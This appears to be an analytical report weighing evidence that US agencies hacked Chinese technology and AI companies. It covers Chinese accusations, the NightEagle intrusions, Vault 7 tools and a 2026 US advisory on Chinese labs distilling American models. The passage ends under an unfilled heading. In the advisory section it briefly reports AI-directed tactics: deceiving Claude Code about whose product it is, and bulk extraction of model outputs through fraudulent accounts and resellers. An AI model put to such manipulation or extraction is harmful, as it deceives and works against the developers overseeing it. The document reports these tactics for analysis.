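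In April 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China published CNCERT's findings on the hacking of a supplier of commercial encryption products. Guo (2025) reported in *最新披露!美对中方大型商用密码产品提供商实施网络攻击* that hackers had reached the system where the company kept the code of three encryption projects. People familiar with the case told Guo that the hackers wanted to find flaws in the code, or alter it, so that they could spy on the company's government customers. The NSA had much the same motive for taking Huawei's code.

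The association made two more accusations in August 2025, both about attacks on military contractors. Claims Journal (2025) calls the association a little-known body backed by China's internet regulator. According to *Military industrial sectors targeted by US cyberattacks* (Cao, 2025), hackers got into the first company's network through Microsoft Exchange and controlled it for a year. They entered the second company, which works on communications and satellite internet, through its electronic document system. Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors* adds that they infected more than 300 devices at the second company and searched for terms such as "military network".

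The two remaining cases have less to do with stealing technology. One concerns alleged cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin in February 2025. China even identified individual suspects, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. Qihoo 360 said it had helped trace the attacks to TAO, according to Feng (2026) in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*.

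The other is the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's text-message service to get into staff members' phones, then using stolen passwords to enter the center's network. Rescana's *MSS Accuses NSA of Multi-Stage Cyberattack Using 42 Tools*, a security company's summary from the days after the announcement, mentions no disruption to the time service.

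| Made public | Victim | Claimed loss | Technical evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Wuhan Earthquake Monitoring Center | Access to seismic sensors | None found by SentinelOne |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Advanced-materials institute | 4.98 GB of business files | Dates, methods, some relay addresses |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Energy technology company | Executives' email, network plans, project data | Dates, methods, partly masked addresses and file names |
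| April 2025 | Asian Winter Games, Harbin | No amount given; over 270,000 attacks from abroad | Attack counts; names of alleged NSA agents |
| April 2025 | Commercial encryption supplier | 950 MB of customer data; 6.2 GB from the code system | Dates, methods, number of relay addresses |
| August 2025 | Defense company | Email of 11 people, including product designs | Dates, methods, countries of the relays |
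| August 2025 | Communications and satellite internet company | No amount given | Dates, methods, countries of the relays |
| October 2025 | National Time Service Center | Phone data and passwords | Timeline and number of tools; no samples or network traces, according to Rescana |

If the figures are accurate, American hackers can repeatedly reach the servers where Chinese technology companies keep their code. The largest amount in the table is 6.2 gigabytes, which the hackers copied from the encryption supplier's code system between May and July 2024. A terabyte of weights is about 160 times as much.

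In August 2026 China's Foreign Ministry brought up the time center again and said Washington had never responded to the accusation. Feng's article on these remarks also quotes an unnamed security expert, who said that another group, active since 2025, had reached large numbers of government office computers by hacking contractors first.

The Chinese government accuses the CIA less often than the NSA. *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up* (Weber, 2025) reports that when the United States and its allies blamed China for a wave of attacks on Microsoft Exchange in 2021, Beijing responded by alleging a CIA campaign against China's aerospace sector, internet companies and government institutions. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are internet companies, but the accusation was not about AI. *APT organization analysis*, published by Qihoo 360's security subsidiary,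 360 Digital Security Group, profiles the CIA's hackers and lists tools including Athena, Grasshopper and Hive. All three names appear in CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017, so the list does not prove that Chinese investigators found the tools on their own.

### Are the accusations credible?

Dakota Cary of SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research group, is the best-known critic of these claims. SentinelOne found that Chinese reports of American hacking reused leaked US documents until 2023, and that from the middle of that year the accusers mostly stopped offering technical evidence. In 2023, a Chinese industry alliance published a long review of American hacking, but fewer than a third of its nearly 150 citations were to Chinese security companies. SentinelOne suspects that China's secrecy laws prevent these companies from publishing their data.

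The timing also looks political. SentinelOne dates the start of the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned Chinese hacking. Global Times mentioned the NSA twice that year and, in connection with hacking, 24 times the next. SentinelOne's follow-up, *China's Covert Capabilities*, found support for this account in a Chinese cybersecurity textbook. Later accusations fit the pattern. Zhang noted in the *South China Morning Post* that CNCERT's December 2024 announcement came as Washington opened an investigation into the Chinese router company TP-Link. CyberScoop pointed out that American officials were also blaming China at the time for a major attack on US telecommunications carriers.

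Timing can explain why Beijing published an accusation, but it isn't evidence of whether the hack took place, because a government would also wait for a useful moment to publish true accusations. SentinelOne itself thinks Chinese companies had probably been writing reports on American hacking, and withholding them, since at least 2016.

CVERC's claims about the hacking group Volt Typhoon are more damaging to its credibility. American officials and companies had accused the Chinese state-linked group of hiding in US infrastructure in preparation for a conflict. In April 2024 CVERC replied that the group was a criminal gang, citing reports by two security companies, ThreatMon and Trellix. Weber says CVERC misrepresented both reports. An agency that misrepresents reports anyone can check might do worse with evidence it keeps secret.

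CNCERT's reports of January 2025 answer part of the critique Cary published eleven months earlier, because they give dates, methods and quantities and don't depend on old leaks. But CNCERT said that the hackers in the materials institute case relied on open-source and generic tools. With no NSA software to compare, the hackers' working hours are almost the only evidence in either report that points specifically to the United States.

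The timing of the attacks is not very strong evidence on its own. Both reports describe attacks mainly between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, mostly from Monday to Friday, which would also fit hackers in Canada or much of South America. CNCERT added that no attacks on the energy company fell on a major American holiday. It counted about 30 attacks between May and October 2023, a period with three holidays that most Americans take off (Memorial Day, Independence Day and Labor Day). Thirty weekdays picked at random would have about an even chance of missing all three.

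The alleged methods resemble American ones, which gives the accusations some support. The NSA's leaked documents describe hiding behind relays and erasing logs, and redirecting browsers to FOXACID is especially characteristic of the agency. However, anyone inventing an accusation could have read the same documents. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* also says that skilled hackers sometimes plant false clues, but that government hackers make real mistakes too.

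Beijing may have good reasons to keep its evidence secret. OODA Loop, a security analysis site, argues that publishing it could expose China's sources and methods. This is plausible, since the NSA would learn exactly what to change in its operations if CVERC published every trace it had found. American intelligence agencies make the same argument about their own secrets. This may explain why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the accusations are true.

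The lack of American denials is weak evidence that the accusations are true, because we would expect the NSA not to deny them either way. The agency declined to comment on the university case in 2022. When The Washington Times (2025) asked it whether Lau's analysis was accurate, a senior official sent a long statement about Chinese hacking that neither confirmed nor denied the break-in. Under the NSA's 2010 rules, whether it had tried to hack a particular organization was top secret, and if it denied only the false accusations, it would reveal which ones were true.

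American intelligence very likely still hacks Chinese technology companies and research institutions, as the Chinese government claims. The Snowden documents showed the NSA doing it, and nothing suggests that the agency lost interest as the rivalry with China grew. The individual cases are less certain. The leaked tools support the claim that the NSA broke into the university, but the company cases reported by CNCERT could have been carried out by the NSA, an allied agency or somebody else with a similar schedule.

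### The attacks on DeepSeek

None of these official accusations names an AI developer as a victim. CNCERT often leaves out the names of companies, but its descriptions of them don't fit DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or any other leading developer. Feng's unnamed expert mentioned large language models among the targets of a hacking group called NightEagle, but didn't name a developer.

The best-known attack on a Chinese AI company hit DeepSeek in January 2025, when its models were attracting attention around the world. XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company QAX, said the attack began on January 3 or 4, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. The attackers first used distributed denial of service (DDoS), which floods a server with traffic from many machines until real users can't get through.

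The flooding got worse toward the end of the month. Another Chinese security company, NSFOCUS, counted three waves between January 25 and 27 (TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*). DeepSeek moved its service to a new address, and the attackers followed. On the evening of January 28, the interface programmers use to access its models was still not fully working, according to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*. On January 30, at least two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, joined the attack, and XLab saw the number of attack commands rise more than a hundredfold (Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025)). Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) identifies the botnets as RapperBot and HailBot.

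DDoS attacks disrupt a service but don't copy anything. In late January, XLab noticed many attempts to guess passwords, the only part of the attack that resembled theft. The state broadcaster CCTV, citing QAX, said the attackers were trying to crack user accounts "in an effort to understand how DeepSeek works", according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025).

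That motive is a guess and not very convincing. Someone who cracked an ordinary user's password would get that user's chats and access to a model that anyone could already use. An employee's password would have been far more useful, but the reports mention only user accounts and don't describe any successful break-in. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its V3 and R1 models, so nobody needed to steal those.

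Chinese media blamed the United States for the attacks on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did not name the attackers. An expert told CCTV that all the IP addresses behind the attacks were American, according to Yeni Şafak, and China Daily reports the same finding from Qihoo 360. The Global Times headline, however, described American addresses as "among thousands" of others. Even if every address had been American, that would show only where the attacking machines were, and the owners of hijacked devices usually don't know what their devices are doing.

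The NSA would have had little reason to flood DeepSeek's servers with traffic if it wanted the company's secrets, because the attack put the engineers on alert. Hackers sometimes use a noisy attack to distract from a quiet one, but no one has published evidence that this happened at DeepSeek.

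## Forensic reports by private security firms

Security companies investigate break-ins for their customers and sometimes publish their findings. In July 2025 the Chinese security company QiAnXin (QAX) described a hacking group that had been spying on China's AI industry, among other targets, since 2023. Its report comes closer to describing the theft of AI secrets than any of the Chinese government's accusations. QiAnXin called the group NightEagle, or APT-Q-95. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time and usually work for a government.

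### NightEagle

QiAnXin's researchers presented their findings at a security conference in Malaysia, then published a technical report, *Exclusive disclosure of the attack activities of the APT group "NightEagle"* (RedDrip7, 2025). In a passage quoted by the security news site CISO2CISO, they wrote that the group had long attacked leading companies and institutions in chips, quantum technology, the military industry, "artificial intelligence, and large language models".

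QiAnXin began investigating after it found that one customer's system was set to start an altered copy of a common networking tool every four hours, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers concluded that hackers had taken over Microsoft Exchange mail servers and could read anyone's mailbox. Cyber Security News' *NightEagle APT Attacking Industrial Systems* reports that the hackers stole email for nearly a year.

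*Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the hackers also targeted source code repositories and backup storage, but doesn't say whether they got anything from either. So NightEagle reached the lowest grade of access, communications, and at least tried for the next one. A company may guard its main copy of a file carefully and neglect the backup, and an AI developer's backups could hold code, documents or even weights.

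However, none of these three accounts mentions model weights or names an AI company that NightEagle broke into. Security companies seldom identify hacked customers, so the missing names are not surprising. But without them, "large language models" could refer to DeepSeek or to a small firm that builds chatbots for banks.

Cyber Security News reports that the group increasingly focused on China's large-model industry and exploited systems running ComfyUI, a free program for generating images with AI. The hackers registered separate web addresses for each target, including one that imitated ComfyUI and another that imitated FastAPI, a toolkit programmers often use to put AI models online. Hackers choose such names to make their traffic look routine to the victim, so some of the victims probably did work with AI. They could still be many kinds of organization, because advertising agencies and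 universities also use ComfyUI.

Hackers outside US intelligence also break into Chinese AI systems. A separate QiAnXin blog post describes a hacker-for-hire group, which it places in Southeast Asia, that attacked AI systems through a ComfyUI plug-in in February 2025 and broke into Chinese AI research servers that April. A Chinese AI company that found an intruder on its servers would therefore need evidence beyond the intrusion itself before blaming the NSA.

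### Why QiAnXin blamed North America

QiAnXin's main evidence is the hackers' working hours. The hackers were active between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time and, according to Cimpanu, never outside those hours. QiAnXin inferred that they worked in the US West Coast time zone.

This conclusion is strange, because West Coast hackers keeping those hours would start at 5 a.m. in winter or 6 a.m. in summer. The East Coast fits much better. A nine-to-five day in Washington runs from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Beijing in summer and from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in winter. Together, these hours make up exactly the window that QiAnXin reported. The NSA and the CIA both have their headquarters near Washington, so QiAnXin's evidence points to them a little more strongly than the firm concluded.

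If the hackers kept US working hours, their activity should have shifted by an hour in Beijing time when US clocks changed in March and November, because China doesn't change its clocks. A clear shift on those dates would rule out most of South America, as well as Europe, where clocks change on different dates. It would not rule out Canada, whose signals intelligence agency works closely with the NSA. The news coverage gives a single window of hours for the whole period and mentions no shift.

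Hackers outside the United States could also have kept these hours. Many Chinese technology companies are known for keeping staff until about 9 p.m., and hackers anywhere might wait until the office was empty before reading the boss's email. But they would need a lot of discipline to do this for two years without a single exception, while people with ordinary office jobs in the United States would do it without trying.

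QiAnXin's other reasons for thinking a government was involved are that the group had plenty of money for servers and web addresses, and that it kept those addresses switched off about 99 percent of the time. According to Cyber Security News, the group rented servers from American companies, but hackers from everywhere else do too.

QiAnXin also suspected that the group had a zero-day in Exchange, which would suggest a skilled and well-funded attacker. Microsoft reviewed the report and said it had "not identified any new actionable vulnerabilities", though it was still investigating. The two companies don't quite contradict each other, because QiAnXin's researchers had seen what the hackers did to the mail servers but had not worked out how.

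QiAnXin did not formally accuse any country, though Cimpanu thinks the "Eagle" in the name is clearly a jab at the United States. Malpedia, a German catalogue of hacking groups and their software, goes further and describes NightEagle as a "North-American, state-sponsored or affiliated group". Its attribution adds no independent support, because the references in its entry include The Hacker News and Cyber Security News, which were both repeating QiAnXin.

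Someone probably stole email from Chinese technology companies for a long time, and the United States is the most likely suspect. No other country so obviously combines the motive, the skill and office hours that match the hackers' activity. But the evidence is weaker than in the Northwestern Polytechnical University hack, which investigators could link to the NSA by comparing the hackers' tools with leaked NSA tools.

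### A second Chinese company on the same group

Qihoo 360 also tracks NightEagle, under the name APT-C-78. On July 3, 2025, the day before QiAnXin published its report, 360 released a tool companies could use to check their Exchange servers for traces of the group. *2025年全球高级持续性威胁（APT）研究报告*, 360's annual survey of hacking groups, published in early 2026, describes the group further.

360's report makes it more likely that the group exists, because the two firms compete and 360 describes a case that sounds different from QiAnXin's. The hackers found a flaw in a web service that a defense-related organization had written for itself, then used the update system of a Chinese security product to infect employees' computers in bulk. AI developers also write many of their own web services, so avoiding foreign software would not have protected them from this group. However, the firms released their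 reports only a day apart, so they had probably shared information and shouldn't count as fully independent sources.

They also disagree about how much NightEagle cares about AI. 360 lists its targets as defense, research, information technology, energy and car manufacturing. AI developers might come under information technology, but 360 doesn't mention them. The high-tech fields it names as targets of North American hackers are semiconductors, quantum technology and advanced materials.

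The same report contains the nearest thing to a count of American hacking in China. 360 lists 28 active groups worldwide and places two of them, APT-C-78 and APT-C-40 (its name for the NSA), in North America. It ranks APT-C-78 eighth among the groups attacking China in 2025, while the NSA is not in the top ten. The ranking is based partly on the number of attacks and victims, so a group would rank low if it broke into only a few places, however important, or if 360 failed to notice it.

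360 says it caught more than 1,300 attacks on China in 2025 by groups from all regions, but gives no figure for North America. It says North American groups became noticeably more active during the year, but its survey for the previous year gave the same rounded total, so any increase from North America isn't visible in the totals. Information technology made up 2 percent of the Chinese organizations affected, compared with 41 percent for government and 24 percent for education.

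Other companies' numbers don't help. NSFOCUS (2026) recorded 308 incidents worldwide in 2025, less than a quarter of what the security firm 360 counted in China alone, so the two firms are clearly counting different things.

Part of the 360 survey repeats what the government had already published. Its chapter on North America lists twelve publications from 2025, three from 360 and nine from government bodies and associations. Those nine include the reports on the hacked energy company and the National Time Service Center. Anyone who treats the survey as separate confirmation of those cases will count some of the evidence twice.

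### CIA tools in Chinese networks

Qihoo 360 had made a more detailed accusation in March 2020, when it said that the CIA had hacked Chinese organizations from September 2008 to June 2019. Its blog post, *The CIA Hacking Group (APT-C-39) Conducts Cyber-Espionage Operation* (kate, 2020), lists aviation organizations, research institutes, the oil industry, large internet companies and government agencies as victims, mainly in Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang. Six of the eight AI developers in this report have their headquarters in those places, but so do many other Chinese companies.

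The accusation depends on Vault 7, the CIA hacking documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Qihoo compared them with malware it had collected in China and found matching commands, encryption methods and file paths. It said it had seen one of the tools, Fluxwire, in attacks on China as early as 2010, seven years before the leak. The malware's build times also fit a working day on the US East Coast.

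This is better evidence than NightEagle's working hours. American prosecutors treated the Vault 7 files as genuine when they charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, with leaking them. SecurityWeek's *CIA Hackers Targeted China in Decade-Long Campaign* notes that companies outside China had already linked the leaked tools to attacks in Europe, Asia and Africa by a group called Longhorn or The Lamberts. So we know that the CIA had the tools and have good reason to think it used them. Qihoo is our only source for the claim that they turned up on Chinese computers, and for the dates.

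Qihoo said it was publishing only part of its data because the matter involved national security. CPO Magazine, which covers privacy and security, criticized the report for relying on already public information and offering little hard evidence. Qihoo also suggested that the CIA may be able to track flights and passengers around the world in real time, but acknowledged that this was a guess.

Qihoo said that in 2011 the hackers attacked a large Chinese internet company using an add-on known from leaked NSA documents. Qihoo didn't name the company or say what the hackers took. The company could have been Alibaba or Tencent, but not ByteDance, which was founded in 2012. In the aviation cases, the hackers mainly targeted the software's developers. Engineers at an AI developer would be attractive targets for the same reason, because they can access the code and the machines that run it.

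The Chinese government's 2021 accusation against the CIA covered much the same kinds of victims as Qihoo's research, so the government may well have relied on that research.

### Evidence from companies outside China

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, gave the Equation Group its name in a February 2015 study. The company found victims in more than 30 countries, including China, ranging from government offices to telecommunications companies and research institutions. Kaspersky did not say that the group was the NSA, but SC Media's *Researchers* describes the group's tools as "widely attributed" to the agency. The study supports the general picture from the Snowden documents, and Kaspersky did not need the Chinese government's help to find victims in China. Kaspersky has its own biases, as a Russian company writing about hackers who also attacked Russia.

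In August 2016 Symantec, an American company, described another very advanced group, now usually called ProjectSauron, and Kaspersky published its own analysis soon afterwards. The group's seven known victims included a Chinese airline. 360 Digital Security Group argues that ProjectSauron is American. Its better argument is that the malware resembles Flame, an earlier spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012. The similarities 360 lists include the ability to steal files from networks that aren't connected to the internet, where a cautious AI developer might keep its best model. 360 also cites the programmers' use of the word "cruft", which students at MIT popularized as slang for junk, but this is very weak evidence because programmers everywhere have picked up the word.

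Symantec's most useful finding came from a 2019 study of Chinese hackers. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a group that researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. On March 31, 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of an Equation Group tool called DoublePulsar. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers, who leaked the NSA's tools, did not release DoublePulsar until April 2017, so that release does not explain how Buckeye got it.

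Symantec doesn't know for certain how Buckeye got the tool. It thinks the evidence best supports the explanation that Buckeye observed an Equation Group attack, captured some of the network traffic and used it to build its own version. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and could attack newer versions of Windows. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's software for managing DoublePulsar and its other tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. Someone who had broken into an NSA server would probably have obtained more. Symantec also considered theft from a badly protected server and a leak by an insider, but thought the evidence for either was weaker. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for European Union institutions, says only that the source of the tool is unknown.

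If Symantec is right, then in early 2016 or earlier the Equation Group attacked a network that Chinese state hackers were watching. The network was probably in China, but it could have been one in a third country that both sides had broken into.

Symantec's finding is unusually strong evidence because Symantec is an American company and had no interest in helping Beijing accuse the NSA. It used its own data on attacks in several countries and didn't depend on anything a Chinese official or company had told it. It published two years before China began its campaign of accusations in 2021. None of the Chinese reports has all of these advantages.

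Even if the capture theory is correct, we don't know which organization the Equation Group was attacking, what the group wanted or whether the attack worked. Symantec's report doesn't connect the attack to a technology company or to AI.

The finding also weakens an argument from the Xi'an university case, that only the NSA could have used its tools on Chinese machines before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec showed that at least one other group already had one of the tools, so a secret tool is less reliable evidence of who carried out an attack than it seems. This does little to clear the NSA in the Xi'an case, since hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security would have little reason to break into a Chinese university with military ties.

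Each time the NSA uses a good hacking tool against a closely monitored Chinese network, it risks letting China obtain the tool. The agency might accept that risk for an important military secret, but not for the weights of a model that its developer could publish a few months later.

### What Chinese and Western companies can see

QiAnXin found NightEagle because it had a customer whose computers it could examine. Chinese security firms have many such customers in China, and Western firms presumably have far fewer. So if American hackers broke into a Chinese AI developer, a Chinese security firm would have by far the best chance of noticing.

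Chinese security firms might not be free to tell the truth about US hacking. 360 formed a joint team with CVERC to investigate the university hack, and its latest survey adopts the government's view of American motives, including a supposed plan to slow China's technological development by stealing core technology. Some Chinese security firms also seem to hack for the state. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) analyzes documents leaked from the security firm KnownSec and presents the firm as part of a spying system that relies on contractors. DomainTools had only 65 document images from a much larger leak, and the images don't show that QiAnXin or 360 does similar work.

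The firms also sell security products, which gives them an incentive to make hackers sound frightening. QiAnXin's post about the hackers in Southeast Asia ends with a list of its products that can detect them, and Western companies routinely do the same.

Western firms, by contrast, rarely write about American hacking at all. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025*, from a Japanese company, covers groups aligned with Russia, China and North Korea. The report on NightEagle attracted attention partly because reports like it are so unusual. Today's General Counsel's *NightEagle Exploits Microsoft Exchange Vulnerability to Target Chinese Tech and Defense* (2025), summarizing an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, calls it "a notable documentation of Western cyber-espionage activity targeting China".

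Western researchers publish many reports, so low output doesn't explain this. 360威胁情报中心's *2017中国高级持续性威胁（APT）研究报告* (2018), an earlier annual survey from the same Chinese company, counted 47 reports on advanced hacking groups by 24 American organizations in 2017. Four Chinese organizations published 18, including 11 from 360 itself. American firms may stay quiet about American hacking out of loyalty, or because the US government is a good customer. They may also see less of it, since most of their customers are in countries that the NSA has less reason to attack.

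Whatever the reason, their silence is almost no evidence of whether the NSA has broken into DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The silence of Chinese security firms is slightly better evidence, because they are in a position to see a break-in and their government likes to publicize American hacking. It is still weak evidence, given that SentinelOne thinks these firms held back reports about American hackers for years.

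Chinese and foreign security firms can both be careless about attribution. QiAnXin complains that its foreign partners label all Chinese-speaking hackers "CN-Nexus", meaning linked to China, even when they work from elsewhere in Asia. The complaint has merit, but QiAnXin placed NightEagle on the US West Coast because of the group's working hours, which may be no more careful.

QiAnXin published some of the web addresses that NightEagle used, whereas CVERC's first report on the university included none. Security firms in other countries could search their own records for those addresses. If they found victims elsewhere, the choice of victims might be better evidence of who the hackers work for than the hours when they are active. No Western company seems to have published the results of such a search.

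## What US agencies have published about Chinese AI companies

US intelligence agencies don't normally admit to breaking into a particular company, but they sometimes publish what they know about one. If they publish something that could only have come from inside the company, that is evidence that they have access. The best document to check for such information is the joint advisory on Chinese AI developers of September 8, 2026. The NSA and the FBI wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks in the United States.

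### What the agencies claimed to know

In an advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024, by sending them millions of requests and training on the answers. Distillation doesn't involve taking a model's weights. The agencies don't suggest that Americans have taken any weights from China, but they do describe some internal activity at the six companies.

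The table lists the agencies' most specific claims. Some come from the advisory's company-by-company account and others from its list of tactics, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes.

| Claim | Simplest source | What that source would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o | Anthropic's and OpenAI's account logs | Whether the data went into those models |
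| MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software, and tried to make it believe it was a MiniMax product | Anthropic's logs | Almost nothing |
| MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Anthropic's logs | Almost nothing |
| DeepSeek asked models to narrate their reasoning step by step | American developers' logs | Almost nothing |
| StepFun spread its requests across pools of employees' accounts | Subscription and payment records | Possibly, that the account holders were employees |
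| Companies used central software that chose the cheapest route to each model and removed identifying data | Logs from several American companies, combined | How the software worked |
| Companies tested whether American developers were deliberately giving them worse answers | Repeated test questions in the logs | How the companies judged the answers |

Besides spying, the NSA advises American organizations on cybersecurity, and it can get much of the information it needs for that work by asking them. Its name on the document is therefore not evidence of hacking.

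### What American companies could see for themselves

When a customer sends a request to Claude or GPT, it goes to servers run by an American company, which can record the request, the account, the payment details and the network address. Most of the claims in the table could be made from these records alone. For example, Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed a big customer suddenly switching to its newest model.

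Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, but the model behind it runs elsewhere, so it has to send out the code it is working on. MiniMax engineers who asked it to analyze their software were sending out pieces of that software, so some of a Chinese developer's code probably reached American servers without anyone breaking in. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned about middlemen who sell access to foreign models, out of concern about similar leaks. This does not establish whether a US agency could lawfully get the code from Anthropic.

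American companies had also published much of this before September. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and focused on coding and using software tools, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in training.

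OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically, and had got around OpenAI's restrictions with third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. This matters for the StepFun claim because OpenAI could apparently tell that the people behind certain accounts worked for DeepSeek, and knew something about the software they had written, yet there is no reason to think it hacked DeepSeek to find this out. Users can reveal who they work for by signing up with their own names, paying with company cards or forgetting to hide their network addresses.

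CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. So American developers had already accused four of the six companies by name. The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI, listed the American models that each company had used, and gave more detail about methods.

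Cloud providers are another likely source. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and Just Security notes that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the government's investigation, so they presumably gave the government their evidence. They compete with the companies they accused, so their interpretation of that evidence calls for some caution. According to SecureWorld, the advisory refers to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts.

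These sources have gaps. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American developers' efforts to catch misuse have had "mixed success". Account logs don't show what happens to a model's answers after they are sent, and Anthropic couldn't say precisely how much the Chinese models had gained from Claude. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*.

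### The middlemen

Many of the requests went through what the agencies call "transfer stations", gray-market services that resell access to American models. According to Lawfare, these services relay queries from Chinese users to companies such as Anthropic and hide where each query came from. The people who run this market make fake identity documents and sometimes travel to poor countries to recruit people who can pass an identity check.

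Resellers of American models may know more about how Chinese developers use those models than the American companies do. *America won't beat the distillation ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how resellers end up with logs of their customers' requests and the models' answers, which are excellent material for distillation. Chinese AI developers may even be subsidizing the resale market by buying these logs.

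An American intelligence agency would find a reseller a much easier target than Moonshot AI. The agency could become a customer, buy the reseller's logs, recruit an employee or hack the business, which is small and probably has poor security. It could then learn which developers were buying, what they wanted and how much they paid, without breaking into a developer's network.

The resellers also make attribution harder. Professors, students and hobbyists use the same services, so heavy traffic from a reseller doesn't prove that an AI developer is distilling anything. And if a developer buys old logs, it may train on Claude's answers without ever sending Claude a request.

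### Details that are harder to explain

The advisory's claims about routing software are its best evidence that the agencies had some information from inside the Chinese companies. Each American company sees only the requests that reach it, so somebody would have to combine records from several companies to learn that a developer's software switched automatically from one provider to another when blocked. The agencies could have done that, but they recommend this kind of sharing as something the industry still needs to set up. It would also be hard to infer from logs that the software chose its routes by price. An engineer, a design document or the code would be a more likely source.

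Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made a similar claim on July 22. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He added that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" to do this. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew.

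Fable 5 came out in June 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The US government had withdrawn Fable over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks, and perhaps much less, to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is too short to train a 2.8-trillion-weight model from scratch, but it could be enough to improve one at the end of its training. This fits the advisory, which describes Moonshot distilling for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both late stages of training.

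Kratsios spoke six days after K3's release, which left little time to examine the model for traces of another one. Anyone could already use K3, but Moonshot was not due to publish its weights for another five days. The government may have combined two facts, that Moonshot was taking Fable's answers in June and that it launched a very good model in July. The claim would then be a reasonable inference that required no source inside Moonshot. Not everyone was convinced that copying explains K3's quality. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told The Information that K3 suggests Chinese developers "might actually just be really good at developing models".

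The agencies' list of American models that Moonshot used may be another clue. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models, but some are odd choices. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines, where OpenAI would have no record of it. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and would have been of little use to a leading developer in 2025. The list also includes two models twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appears again under its other name, Nano Banana, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears again as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking", which is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on.

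Google and Anthropic probably wouldn't describe their own products this way. The list looks more like a reseller's catalog, or perhaps a settings file from Moonshot's own routing software. The catalog is more likely, because it would be public or nearly so. It's also possible that someone in Washington merged several lists without checking them.

No analyst seems to have argued publicly for or against the idea that the advisory reveals American access to Chinese developers' networks. Commentators have paid more attention to the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present this awareness as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction. Stan also distinguishes awareness from direction. If the NSA were reading the executives' email, it might well know for certain whether officials in Beijing had been told, but it might still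 write "likely" to avoid revealing that it knew.

The same problem affects everything in the advisory. Agencies wrote it for the public, and they normally remove details that would expose a secret source. Even if the NSA had excellent access to StepFun, it might publish only what StepFun would expect Anthropic to know. The fact that account logs could explain most of the advisory is therefore weak evidence against hacking.

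China's reaction also gives little indication of whether the US stole the information, because complaining of theft would have meant admitting that the information was true. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

### Dates that don't fit

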